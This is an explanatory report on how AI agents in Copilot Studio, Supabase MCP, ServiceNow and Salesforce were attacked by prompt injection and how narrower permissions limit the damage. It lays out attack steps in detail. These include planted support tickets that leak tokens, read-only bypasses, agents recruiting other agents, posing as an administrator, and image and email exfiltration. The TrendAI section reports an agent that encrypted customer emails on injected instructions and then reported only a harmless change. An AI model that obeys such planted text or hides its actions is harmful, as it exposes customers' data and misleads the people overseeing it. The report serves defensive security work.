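Copilot Studio can also ask the user to confirm before a tool runs. The setting is off by default, and Microsoft recommends it for sensitive work or for changes made on a user's behalf. Confirmation could protect an honest customer whose agent has read an attacker's text. It would not have stopped the attack in Tenable's test, because the customer was the attacker and would have confirmed the free trip.

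### Leaving fields out of a standard action

Makers can sometimes restrict which fields an agent can fill in without building a workflow. SPGuides' *Create SharePoint List Item Using Copilot Studio [Step By Step]* is a tutorial for an agent that submits employees' leave requests to a SharePoint list. The list has a status column, which can be set to "Approved", and a column for the manager's comments. The maker adds columns to the "create item" action individually. The tutorial adds the dates, type of leave and reason but leaves out the status and the manager's comments, so the agent gives employees no input for approving their own leave.

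The tutorial covers creating records, not updating them, and Tenable doesn't explain how its agent came to have write access to the price. Yeeflow, another no-code platform, has an update tool that starts with only the record's ID, and the company instructs builders in its manual to add only the fields the agent needs to modify. That is a good default because users will report a missing field, but they won't report one the agent doesn't need.

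The account behind the tool may still be able to change the omitted fields. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* explains that a connector asks the agent's users to sign in with their own credentials by default. The maker can supply their own credentials instead, as the SPGuides tutorial does. Microsoft warns that this may let users do things that only the maker's account is allowed to do. A travel company's customers are unlikely to have accounts in its SharePoint, so a maker building a booking agent would have a strong reason to supply their own credentials.

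Administrators can require every tool to use the user's own credentials. This setting was already in preview when Tenable published its test, and Microsoft scheduled the full release for August 2026. With it on, agents that run in the background stop working when there is no user to sign in. The setting also wouldn't have protected the price. If a customer's own account can edit the whole booking record, the customer can set the price to zero through the agent or directly in SharePoint.

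Tenable recommends restricting fields even if this means splitting the data store. The travel company could keep dates and guest numbers in one list, and prices and card details in another that the agent's account can't open. Someone who stole the agent's credentials could still disrupt bookings, but couldn't change a price or read a card number. The billing software would need its own account with access to the second list.

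### Microsoft's position

Neither Tenable's article nor the coverage in Ynetnews and Petri includes a response from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, from spring 2026, discusses the general problem but doesn't mention the test. Microsoft acknowledges there that an agent can be "working as designed" and still do things a person would be unlikely to approve, for instance because its permissions are too broad.

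The same article presents Copilot Studio's predefined actions as a safeguard, and adds that an agent can't give itself new tools unless someone republishes it. That prevents an attacker from adding a tool through the chat, but it wouldn't have stopped Tenable's researchers, who needed only the tools the agent already had.

Microsoft has also made it easier to see what agents do and which data is sensitive. Directions on Microsoft (2026), from an independent analyst firm, describes tools that can monitor and block an agent's actions in real time. Because "update item" is an ordinary action for this agent, such a tool would catch the free trip only if it checked the new value and flagged a price of $0 as wrong.

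Makers can now see sensitivity labels on individual columns in Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications. A Microsoft notice republished by the IT company itelio gives the release date as 30 June 2026. A label on a price or card column could prompt a maker to leave that column out of a tool, but the notice doesn't describe any way for labels to block changes. Tenable's agent also kept its reservations in SharePoint rather than Dataverse, so its maker would have had to protect the price field by restricting the tool's inputs or moving the prices elsewhere.

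## Database assistants that read customers' support tickets

Tenable's travel agent could take three narrow actions. Developers often give an assistant far more power through a single tool that runs any command the model writes in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. What the assistant can do then depends almost entirely on the permissions of the database account the tool uses, so auditors can learn little from a list of its tools.

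Two security companies have tested attacks on such an assistant when it also reads messages from customers. General Analysis, which sells security testing for AI systems, published its test in mid-2025, and TrendAI published one in 2026. Both tests used systems set up for the purpose, so there were no real victims.

### A support ticket that asked for tokens

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL (Postgres) databases for other companies and publishes an MCP server that lets a coding assistant such as Cursor work with those databases. In General Analysis's scenario, Cursor uses that server to reach a support desk's database. One table holds tickets and another holds the messages in each ticket's thread. According to Tansive, which makes software for running agents, a third table, integration_tokens, holds secret API keys, which programs use to access other services.

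The database has row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows each account may see or change. Such rules can let customers read their own threads while keeping them out of the token table. But the assistant holds the key to service_role, an account that, according to Supabase's *Postgres Roles*, bypasses row-level security. The steps below follow Simon Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), a short account by the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection":

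1. The attacker, posing as an ordinary customer, writes a message in a support ticket. Part of it tells the assistant to copy the token table into the thread.
2. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets.
3. The assistant reads the message and treats the attacker's text as part of its task.
4. It reads integration_tokens. The database allows this because row-level security doesn't apply to service_role.
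5. It adds a message containing the tokens to the ticket's thread.
6. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

After the fourth step, the tokens have reached the model, and perhaps the developer's screen, but the attacker can see neither. In the fifth step, the model writes the tokens to a row that the attacker's account is allowed to read. Row-level security then works as intended and shows the attacker the tokens as the newest message on their support ticket.

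The developer asked only for a list of tickets, which requires no write permission. Without that permission, the assistant could have followed the attacker's instructions as far as the fourth step, but it couldn't have posted the result. With write permission, the attacker also gets keys to other services, so the assistant's permissions expose more than the database.

### Three conditions for stealing data

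Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The Supabase connection had all of them:

| Condition | In the demonstration | Permission that allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The table of tokens | Read any table |
| Exposure to untrusted content | The customer's message | Read support messages |
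| A way to send data out | A new message in the customer's thread | Add support messages |

People usually create this combination by connecting several MCP servers, such as one that reads private files and another that sends email. Willison points out that Supabase's server provided all three capabilities by itself, as GitHub's had before it. A company that looks only for dangerous combinations of integrations would miss a single server that has all three.

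Willison argues that a company mixing tools from different sources can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination. He considers filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks inadequate, since an attacker can keep rewording the text until something gets through. Of the three elements, the route for sending data out is generally the easiest to remove. The developer who wanted a list of tickets didn't need write access, so it could have been removed without losing anything. A support agent that replies to customers is harder to protect, because posting messages is its job.

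An attacker needs all three conditions to steal data. To damage it, untrusted content and a write permission are enough: the attacker can falsify a price or wipe a table even if the agent cannot send anything out.

### Supabase's changes, tested against the attack

Supabase replied in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, which reports that no customer had suffered a known data leak through MCP. The writer at first disputed the set-up on the grounds that no security team would approve it. But the company decided it had to plan for such set-ups because many of its users have no security team and build directly on their production databases.

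Supabase also objected, correctly, that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which it described as "fully enforced". But the rules gave no protection in the demonstration, because service_role is exempt from them. Supabase conceded that the demonstration's server ran with higher privilege.

Some of its defences work on the model. The server wraps query results in a warning not to follow instructions found in the data, and Supabase tested this on weaker models that fall for injections more easily. It also experimented with a second model to detect dangerous content. Supabase reports that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its other measures restrict what the assistant can do or reach:

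| Measure | Would it have stopped the demonstration? |
|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Yes, when the assistant tried to post the tokens |
| Access to one project only | No, because the tickets and tokens were in the same database |
| Switching off groups of tools | No, because the assistant reads tickets and steals tokens with the same SQL tool |
| Tokens limited by project and type of operation | Only if the limit blocks writes, since the same permission covers reading tickets and reading tokens |
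| Approving each tool call by hand | Only if the developer noticed and refused |
| Keeping agents away from production data | Yes, since there would be no real tokens to steal |

#### Read-only mode

Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode when Willison wrote about the attack. This mode runs the assistant's SQL under a Postgres account that can't write. According to Supabase, it also disables eleven tools that make changes. One of them deploys code to Supabase's servers, which could otherwise have given an attacker another way to send data out.

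In read-only mode, the assistant could still fetch every token and show them to the developer. Glama, in a review of Supabase's server, identifies the account used in this mode as supabase_read_only_user. Supabase's standard database set-up gives that account a predefined role that, according to PostgreSQL's documentation, allows it to read all tables. The set-up also exempts the account from row-level security. The assistant could also still read the project's logs and the code of its server functions.

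An attacker would need a different way to get the data out, and another tool connected to the same assistant might provide one. Willison warns that any tool able to contact a website, load an image or show the user a link can leak data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a test by Abi Raghuram on the AI agent in Notion, a note-taking and document service. Hidden text in a PDF led the agent to put confidential customer data into a web search, which sent the data to an outside address. Few reviewers would count a web search as a write permission. Read-only mode blocks leaks that depend on writing through Supabase's server, but it has no effect on tools from elsewhere.

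The setting is also part of the address the assistant uses to connect. Text in a support ticket can't change that address, but someone who steals a full-access Supabase token can connect without the setting, so the token itself has to carry the limit too.

#### Narrower tokens

Supabase listed such tokens among its plans in September 2025, but until August 2026 a personal access token could do anything its owner's account could, in every project. Supabase (2026) announced narrower tokens from 10 August, initially for a small group of users. These didn't work with the MCP server at first, so a developer who needed a token for it still had to create one with full access.

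Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each MCP tool requires, and the dashboard now creates limited tokens by default. A token can be limited to one project's database, but not to particular tables within it. The SQL tool requires only permission to read the database. The documentation lists "run a query" under both read-only and read-and-write access, but it doesn't explain what happens when a read-only token sends SQL that writes data. A company should test this before relying on a read-only token to prevent writes.

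Full-access tokens remain available, and existing ones continue to work. They cover every project the owner can reach, including projects created after the token, so they gain permissions over time without anyone granting them.

#### Approval and production data

Supabase recommends that developers keep manual approval on, so that the assistant asks before each tool call. A developer who read the SQL in the fifth step would probably have stopped it. But Supabase expects people to tire of approving requests and warns that an attacker may push the important part of a request off the screen.

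An experiment by Anthropic suggests that approval fatigue is a serious problem. Willison reports that Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a session in which it had replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the result while making an automatic alternative the default in its coding tool, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Even so, an approval step that most people click through is a poor substitute for removing the permission.

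Supabase's strongest advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. It recommends using a development database or a copy with the real data masked. That suits a developer building a support system, but the developer in the demonstration wanted to see customers' latest tickets, which exist only in production, so the company needs another tool for that job.

Supabase offers a second MCP server that works through the application's own interface and keeps its existing permissions and row-level security rules. Support staff could use this server to read tickets without gaining access to the token table, as long as the rules block them from that table and nobody connects the server with the service_role key.

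### A read-only server that accepted writes

Supabase's read-only mode relies on a database account without write permission. Other products have used the same label for a weaker check. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* tested a Postgres MCP server built from Anthropic's source code. The server's packaged version on Docker Hub, a software-sharing site, had more than 100,000 downloads. The server was supposed to let a model inspect a database but not change it.

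TrendAI connected it to a support agent. The agent could read customers' tickets and a table of authentication tokens, and its instructions were to answer tickets in a comments table that customers could see. A truly read-only connection wouldn't let the agent post those replies, and TrendAI doesn't explain how ordinary replies would have reached the table.

To enforce read-only access, the server opened a read-only transaction before each query. A transaction is a group of database commands that succeed or fail together, and Postgres blocks any write inside a read-only one. But the server sent the model's SQL to Postgres as a single string, which could contain several commands. The model could end the transaction with the first command and write to the database with the next. Postgres allowed the write because the server's database account had write permission.

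TrendAI planted instructions in a support ticket. The agent followed them in two calls, first reading every token and then writing the tokens into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could collect them. The result was the same as in the Supabase demonstration, although this company would have believed it had already blocked the way for data to leave.

Asking an AI system about the connection might not have revealed the problem. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet examine the server through Cursor, it first concluded that the server was read-only. It found the flaw after they asked whether it was sure.

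The flaw had been known for some time. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), from another company that sells security products, gives the history:

- In November 2024 a researcher reported the flaw, eight days after the server's first release.
- In April 2025 Datadog reported it independently and supplied a fix.
- In May 2025 Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the project, but the packages people downloaded still contained the flaw.
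- In August 2025 Datadog made the flaw public. People were still downloading one of the packages about 21,000 times a week.

TrendAI reported the Docker version in January 2026, and Docker then removed it. Neither company describes an attack on a real user. The flaw was of little use to an outsider before anyone connected a model to the server, because few people would type such a command into their own query tool. Once an agent was reading support tickets, anyone who could file one could try to exploit the flaw.

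### Enforcing read-only access in the database

A database account without write permission would have stopped TrendAI's attack. Postgres checks every command against the account's permissions, whether or not the command runs in a read-only transaction. The agent could still have ended the read-only transaction, but Postgres would then have rejected the command to add the comment.

Datadog Security Labs recommends such an account but identifies one remaining gap. The server reused database connections between requests, so an attacker could change a connection's settings and disrupt other people's queries, though not change any records. For instance, setting the connection's time limit to one millisecond would make those queries fail until the server replaced the connection.

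Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a similar problem in 2026 with its own Postgres MCP server, which checked SQL against a list of forbidden commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) explains that the list was incomplete, so crafted SQL could change data despite the read-only setting. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse consequence, which was that an attacker could run commands on the machine hosting the database even when the MCP server was in its default read-only mode. The attack worked if a company ran its own Postgres server and the MCP server used an administrator account or one allowed to start programs.

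AWS fixed both flaws, but its main advice in each notice is to use an account with only the permissions the work requires, "so that the database itself enforces the boundary". For an assistant that lists tickets, that account could be limited to connecting to the database and reading the two support tables. AWS also suggests making the account's transactions read-only by default. A program can change that default during a session, so the company should still withhold write permissions from the account.

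Vivek (2026) reports in *MCP Servers for SQL* that the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 MCP servers, including MariaDB's official one. Vivek advises starting with a restricted account. Vivek's company sells a service that includes read-only database access, but this advice is free to follow. An account that can't write may still be able to read far too much. Forkast, which covers another bypass in Postgres MCP Pro, recommends an account that can't read files on the database's server.

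The restricted account also limits a thief who has the database password and bypasses the MCP server.

### When the agent has to write

TrendAI's second test used an agent that needed write access to set the priority of each new support ticket after reading it. A scheduled task started the agent at regular intervals, with nobody watching. The agent ran on GPT-4o in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and had read and write access to an ordinary Postgres database through an MCP server.

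The researchers submitted a ticket through the public support form and hid instructions in the description. The agent switched on Postgres's encryption functions, then replaced every email address in the customer table with encrypted text. Finally, it set the ticket's priority and reported only that change. The agent had standing instructions not to explain its database operations, so an employee reading the report would have seen no sign of trouble.

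Customers could no longer log in or reset their passwords by email, and the company couldn't send them receipts. An attacker could then demand money for the passphrase. TrendAI believes an investigator might be able to extract the passphrase from the log of changes that Postgres keeps, so the company might not have to pay. Managed database services usually keep these logs for several days, but a company that runs its own Postgres server may lose them within minutes or hours unless it has turned on archiving.

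The researchers needed seven versions of the text before it worked reliably, and they used ChatGPT to help write it. They repeated the attack with Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, and with two other agent programs. TrendAI doesn't give success rates for these models.

All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models resist injection much better. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's automatic mode. The test covered 72 scenarios in two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so it doesn't show how a support agent built on other software would behave. Willison himself responds by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

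The agent in this test had permission to change the email column but didn't need it. To set a priority, it only had to change one column in the ticket table. An account limited to reading tickets and changing that column could not have altered any email addresses. The agent also didn't need permission to add functions to the database. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* argues that assigning permissions by role isn't enough, because the agent had legitimate authority to change the email column. Elsewhere, the article recommends limiting write access to the priority column, as part of a design with separate agents for reading and writing.

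The argument is stronger for TrendAI's third test, the passport test mentioned earlier. A Claude Code agent read the text of a customer's passport, saved the details in a database and showed them to the customer to confirm. Hidden text in a passport image led the agent to look up other customers' passports and copy their details into the issuing authority field of the attacker's record. The confirmation page then showed those details to the attacker. The researchers generated 200 versions of the hidden text and tried each on 13 models, and the attack worked at least partly on models from most developers.

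This agent needed to write to the customer's record, and the customer needed to see the result, so the company couldn't stop data from leaving this way without ending the service. It also couldn't block access to the passport table, which the agent used for every customer. TrendAI recommends row-level security that limits the agent to the current customer's row, so the same injected instructions couldn't make it copy other customers' passport data.

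That only works if the agent's account is subject to the rules, which service_role is not, and if the database receives the current customer's identity. As with the travel agent's bookings, that identity should come from the login system, not from the model. Vivek gives the same advice.

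## ServiceNow's built-in agents

TrendAI's row-level rules work only if the database can identify the user behind each request. ServiceNow's agents pass that information on, since by default they act with the permissions of whoever started them. The security company AppOmni found two ways for an attacker to exploit this default. In November 2025 it showed that an agent started by an administrator could follow instructions in text written by an attacker. In January 2026 it described BodySnatcher, a flaw that let an outsider start an agent while posing as an administrator.

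Aaron Costello, who then led AppOmni's security research, carried out both attacks as tests, and neither has any known victims. AppOmni sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents and launched it in the same month as the earlier finding (AppOmni, 2025).

### What the platform holds and what its agents do

Large organisations use ServiceNow to handle requests from employees and customers, such as reporting a broken laptop, ordering a new one or resetting a password. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) reports that 85% of Fortune 500 companies use the platform. ServiceNow's customers keep personal details, health records and financial data in it, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The platform stores records in tables, including one for user accounts and another for the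 roles each user has.

Now Assist is ServiceNow's name for its generative AI features. Its agents carry out tasks in IT support, human resources and customer service on behalf of users, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist and Agentic AI glossary*. Each agent has its own tools. A component called the Orchestrator coordinates the agents, and an agent that cannot proceed can send it a request for help. Customers can build their own agents or use ready-made ones from ServiceNow.

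An administrator sets who may start an agent and, separately, whose permissions it uses once it runs. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* warns that people often mistake the list of who may start an agent for a limit on what it can do. By default, an agent runs with the roles of the person, workflow or other agent that started it, so its permissions can change from one run to the next. An agent that summarises tickets has few permissions when a new employee starts it, but has all of an administrator's permissions when an administrator starts it. An auditor who records a single list of permissions for each agent will miss these changes.

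A company can instead give the agent its own account, which ServiceNow calls an AI user, with fixed roles. G then stays the same, and the company can match it to N. But if the account has more permissions than the people allowed to start the agent, they can use those extra permissions through the agent, a vulnerability known as the confused deputy problem.

### How one agent recruits another

ServiceNow's agents can find one another and hand over work even if nobody has put them in a workflow together. AppOmni traced this to three defaults:

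- Both of the language models that customers could choose for their agents supported it.
- ServiceNow puts agents on the same team when a company publishes them to the same channel, such as its chatbot.
- ServiceNow marks every published agent as discoverable, so the Orchestrator can pick it for a task.

Costello tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which only an administrator could use. One could read support tickets and summarise them. The other, Record Management, could read, create and update records. Costello also set up an account for a junior user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack went like this:

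1. The junior user files a ticket. Its description tells any agent reading it to copy the text of someone else's ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary.
2. The administrator asks the ticket-reading agent to deal with the new ticket.
3. That agent has no tool for copying text between tickets, so the Orchestrator finds Record Management.
4. Record Management reads the other ticket and writes its contents into the junior user's ticket.
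5. The junior user opens their own ticket and reads the confidential text.

Record Management and the ticket reader both ran with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped the junior user from opening the other ticket, but ServiceNow applied them to the administrator, who was allowed to open it. The ticket reader could do less than Record Management only because it lacked the tool.

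A reviewer therefore has to check the whole team of agents. An injected instruction can trigger any action that a discoverable agent on the team has a tool for, as long as the person who started the conversation is allowed to perform it. Adding one powerful agent lets every agent already on the team call on its tools, including agents that a reviewer approved months ago. Willison's three conditions for stealing data were also split between the two agents. The ticket reader brought in the untrusted text, while Record Management provided the private data and a way to send it out.

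In other tests, Costello got agents to email the contents of records to an outside address and to give a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. ServiceNow now turns on prompt injection detection by default, according to its *Now Assist release notes*, but that change alone wouldn't have affected Costello's results.

### ServiceNow's position and AppOmni's advice

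ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. It revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but discovery was still on by default when AdExchanger covered the finding in early 2026.

ServiceNow has a point, since no access check failed and the feature exists so that specialised agents can cooperate. But a customer who publishes an agent to summarise tickets hasn't decided to connect it to one that rewrites them. Costello wants discovery to be off by default, so that companies that need it could still turn it on.

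AppOmni recommends supervised mode, which requires the user's approval before a tool runs, for any tool that changes records or sends email. Another setting can override this and let agents use all their tools without approval. It is off by default, and companies should leave it off. AppOmni's claim that these attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision is too strong. An administrator who approves requests without reading them would let the same attack through, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

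AppOmni also advises companies to split their agents into teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. This doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, because an agent that reads tickets can't recruit another agent if it is alone on its team. Finally, AppOmni recommends monitoring agents for actions that don't fit the original task, which its own product does.

In December 2025 ServiceNow added a control called role masking, which limits an agent to some of the roles of the user who starts it. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that people who build agents now have to configure it. A company could use it to run the ticket reader with only a support worker's role, even when an administrator starts it. If the limit also applied to any agent the ticket reader recruited, an attacker could no longer use these agents to make someone an administrator. The attacker could probably still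 use them to copy one ticket into another, because support workers need to read and edit tickets. Chen describes the limit passing from a workflow to its agents and their skills but doesn't mention recruitment, so a company should test whether the limit also applies to recruited agents.

### BodySnatcher: posing as an administrator

Role masking and access rules both depend on ServiceNow identifying the user correctly. In October 2025 Costello found that an outsider who knew someone's email address could act as that person.

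The weakness was in how other programs connect to Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. Employees can write to it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow therefore has to check that a message comes from an approved program, which identifies itself with a secret that works like a password, and then link the sender to a user account.

ServiceNow got both steps wrong when it extended this connection to AI agents. It shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any company where the new connection was active. The connection also matched senders to accounts by email address, without requiring a password or a second login step. An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.

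AppOmni considers these faults fairly minor by themselves. Virtual Agent follows fixed scripts, and its replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. At most, the attacker could send support staff a request in the administrator's name. But Costello found that a message to Virtual Agent could trigger an internal script that starts AI agents.

The attacker didn't need prompt injection, as Willing points out in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* (2026). The agent received what looked like an ordinary request from an administrator and carried it out. A model that resists injection better would not have helped, because creating accounts is a normal task for an administrator.

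### From one new record to every permission

Costello used Record Management again, this time for its tool that could create a record in any table. In November AppOmni had described the same agent as limited to tickets and other task records, and it doesn't explain the difference. Posing as an administrator, Costello asked the agent to create two records and then reset a password:

| Step | What changes | What the attacker has afterwards |
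|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | A tool that creates records, used under someone else's name |
| 1 | The agent adds a row to the user table | A new account with no roles |
| 2 | The agent adds a row to the role table, linking the account to the administrator role | An account with full administrator permissions |
| 3 | The attacker sets a password through the "Forgot password" page | A direct login as an administrator |

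The tool could only create records, not change or delete them. But ServiceNow uses the role table to decide what each user may do, so adding a row there can give a user more access. After the third step, the attacker could read, change and delete everything on the platform. A reviewer who listed "create records" as a single permission would have been accurate but would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with the tool.

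ServiceNow allowed these writes because the attacker was posing as an administrator. If the email address had belonged to an ordinary employee, the access rules should have rejected the new row in the role table. The new account still helped the attacker a great deal, because until then they could act only through an agent whose replies they couldn't see, and they would have lost that access when ServiceNow changed the secret.

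If there were fewer administrators, attackers would have fewer email addresses worth using. ServiceNow calls one role that grants everything "the opposite of least privilege", and in 2026 it added more than 188 narrower administrator roles.

Blocking writes to the user and role tables would have stopped this version of the attack. But Costello points out that an attacker could instead have told the agent to create an interface that lets anyone access the company's data without logging in. Allowing writes only to a few listed tables, such as tickets, is therefore safer than blocking writes to the dangerous ones.

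Even ticket settings can be dangerous if they contain code. According to HeadTopics' *Varonis報告：ServiceNow AI Platformの深刻なセッション乗っ取り脆弱性*, the security vendor Varonis reported in November 2026 that users with certain limited roles could plant a script in a ticket template and take over the session of an administrator who applied it. ServiceNow has fixed a related flaw and has no evidence that anyone exploited it.

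An administrator's access can also extend beyond ServiceNow. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that BodySnatcher could have let an attacker manipulate connected systems such as Salesforce. Cal-CSIC's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identified in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), a California state advisory on a different flaw, warns that an attacker could create administrator accounts and might also run commands on the servers that link the platform to other systems.

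### Why supervised mode didn't stop it

The tool that created the records was already in supervised mode, and the agent asked for confirmation before adding each one. As with the travel agent, this didn't stop the attack, because the agent asked the user in the conversation, and Costello was posing as that user. Costello couldn't see the question, but only had to wait about ten seconds and send an approval.

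A second login step would have stopped BodySnatcher before it reached an agent. ServiceNow lets customers require one when a connection links a sender to an account, and AppOmni recommends requiring it for every such connection. The requirement only works if the setting is on and the script that links the accounts also carries out the check.

### An agent that customers never chose

Costello told The Stack that ServiceNow gave the agent as an example to every customer that got its AI. For any company that didn't need the agent, all its permissions were excess privilege. If nobody there had used it, they were also latent privilege, which a usage report would have revealed.

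Costello found that an agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user had permission to start it. According to AppOmni, people generally believed that the company first had to deploy the agent to a channel, such as the chatbot, so customers also had reason to think that an unused agent was out of reach. Because ServiceNow had shipped the agent, it had the same identifier at every customer. An attacker could prepare the request once and reuse it against other companies.

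AppOmni advises companies to switch off agents they don't use. AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's product for managing AI systems, lists active agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days. Switching one off is less risky than removing a single permission from an agent in daily use, since an administrator can switch it back on if someone needs it.

ServiceNow has since let customers add or remove tools in its built-in agents, according to its *Now Assist AI Agents release notes*. New installations also block each agent until the customer has set who may start it, whereas earlier versions allowed access by default. Existing customers have to opt in to this block. It would not have stopped BodySnatcher if the administrator was among the users allowed to start the agent.

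Some built-in automation still arrives switched on. ServiceNow's *Combined Now Assist for IT Service Management (ITSM) release notes* describe the workflow that helps staff with incidents as "active by default". Companies also lose track of agents from other sources. ServiceNow, which sells software for registering agents, surveyed UK security leaders and found that 24% had discovered unregistered agents in production, according to ITPro's October 2026 article *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*.

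### The fix and the evidence of exploitation

Costello reported BodySnatcher on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts by changing the secret and removing Record Management. It also gave updates to customers who run the software themselves. ServiceNow did not publish the flaw until January, and told Costello it had waited to give those customers time to install the update.

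MITRE's public entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent better than the faulty login.

ServiceNow said in January 2026 that it knew of no one exploiting the flaw against customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. An attack could have been hard to spot, because the platform would have treated the attacker's requests as the administrator's. A company can still check for administrator accounts that nobody recognises. It can no longer rely on ServiceNow's log of the tools its agents ran, because entries from before the fix had expired by the end of November 2026. Entries are kept for 13 months, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*.

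## Salesforce customer records

Researchers attacked Salesforce's agents by filling in a public web form and waiting for an employee to ask the agent about it. BodySnatcher, by contrast, let an outsider start an agent in an administrator's name. Companies keep contacts, deals and support cases in Salesforce, so a single agent manipulated this way can expose a lot of customer data.

An attacker can also bypass the agent by stealing the token that another product uses to connect to Salesforce. Attackers have done this to hundreds of companies, whereas the agent attacks described here were all tests by researchers.

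### A web form that feeds the agent

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building and running agents. Companies can use it alongside Web-to-Lead, which turns website form entries into leads, or records of possible customers. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* mentions conference attendees as people who might fill in such a form. The form doesn't require a login, so anyone can put text into the sales database. When a salesperson later asks the agent about new leads, the model reads that text.

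Three security companies have used this route:

| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Found by | Noma Security | Capsule Security | Zenity |
| Data copied in the test | Leads' email addresses | Lead records in bulk | Data on leads and existing customers |
| How the data left | An image in the agent's answer | An email from the agent | An image, or a link preview in Slack |

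Noma, Capsule and Zenity all sell security for AI agents, so they had a commercial reason to publicise these flaws, but Salesforce acknowledged or fixed each one. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its platform, according to SecurityWeek. Capsule launched on the day it published PipeLeak, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). Zenity's *Salesforce Agentforce Security Platform* advertises a product specifically for Agentforce.

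### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10. The steps below follow Willison, in *ForcedLeak*:

1. The attacker fills in a company's lead form and includes instructions for the agent.
2. An employee asks Agentforce about the lead.
3. The agent treats the instructions as part of its task and looks up the email addresses of the company's leads.
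4. It adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the email addresses.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the web address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The agent only reads leads and displays an answer, without changing any record in Salesforce. A reviewer who looked only for write permissions would have found nothing to remove.

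Salesforce already restricted the domains its pages could load images from, but one approved domain had expired, so an attacker could register it and receive the image requests. Salesforce first corrected its list of approved domains, then enforced Trusted URLs, a control meant to keep links and images from unapproved domains out of an agent's answers. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

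Willison considers ForcedLeak a classic case of the three conditions for stealing data. Salesforce's fix addressed only one of them, the agent's ability to send data out. Strangers could still get text to the model, and the agent could still read the same records.

### PipeLeak and the agent's own email

Capsule showed in April 2026 that the agent could also send data out by email. The attack again began with a lead form and an employee who asked the agent to review the lead. The agent then fetched lead records in bulk and emailed them to the attacker, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Trusted URLs didn't prevent this because email was one of the agent's approved tools.

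Capsule found no limit on how much data the Salesforce agent would send, and the employee saw no sign that any had left, as VentureBeat reports in *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). Capsule had found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. There, an agent emailed customer data to an outsider even though Microsoft's safety checks had flagged the request as suspicious. Data-leak detection software raised no alarm because the agent had used a legitimate Outlook action.

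A company whose agent only summarises leads could have blocked this route by removing the agent's permission to send email. For Copilot Studio, VentureBeat suggests letting agents send email only to the company's own domains. Neither measure suits an agent that replies to leads. Limiting it to the address on the lead would also fail, because the attacker filled in that address. A company that uses such an agent has to limit what it can read.

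CSO Online reports that Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the data exfiltration "configuration-specific" because customers could choose to require human approval. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, disagreed, telling VentureBeat that if a person has to approve every operation, "it's not really an agent".

A company can require approval for outgoing email alone, so the objection goes too far. The bigger weakness is that an employee may approve an email without reading it.

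Reports differ on whether Salesforce fixed PipeLeak. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes it as patched, while Capsule told VentureBeat that the email route was still open.

### SalesBleed and the query tool

Zenity published SalesBleed on 24 September 2026. The attack used the same form, and an employee again had to ask Agentforce to process the lead. The General CRM subagent, which answered the request, had a tool named Query Records. According to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, this tool could read leads and accounts in Zenity's test. Accounts are the records of companies that a business deals with.

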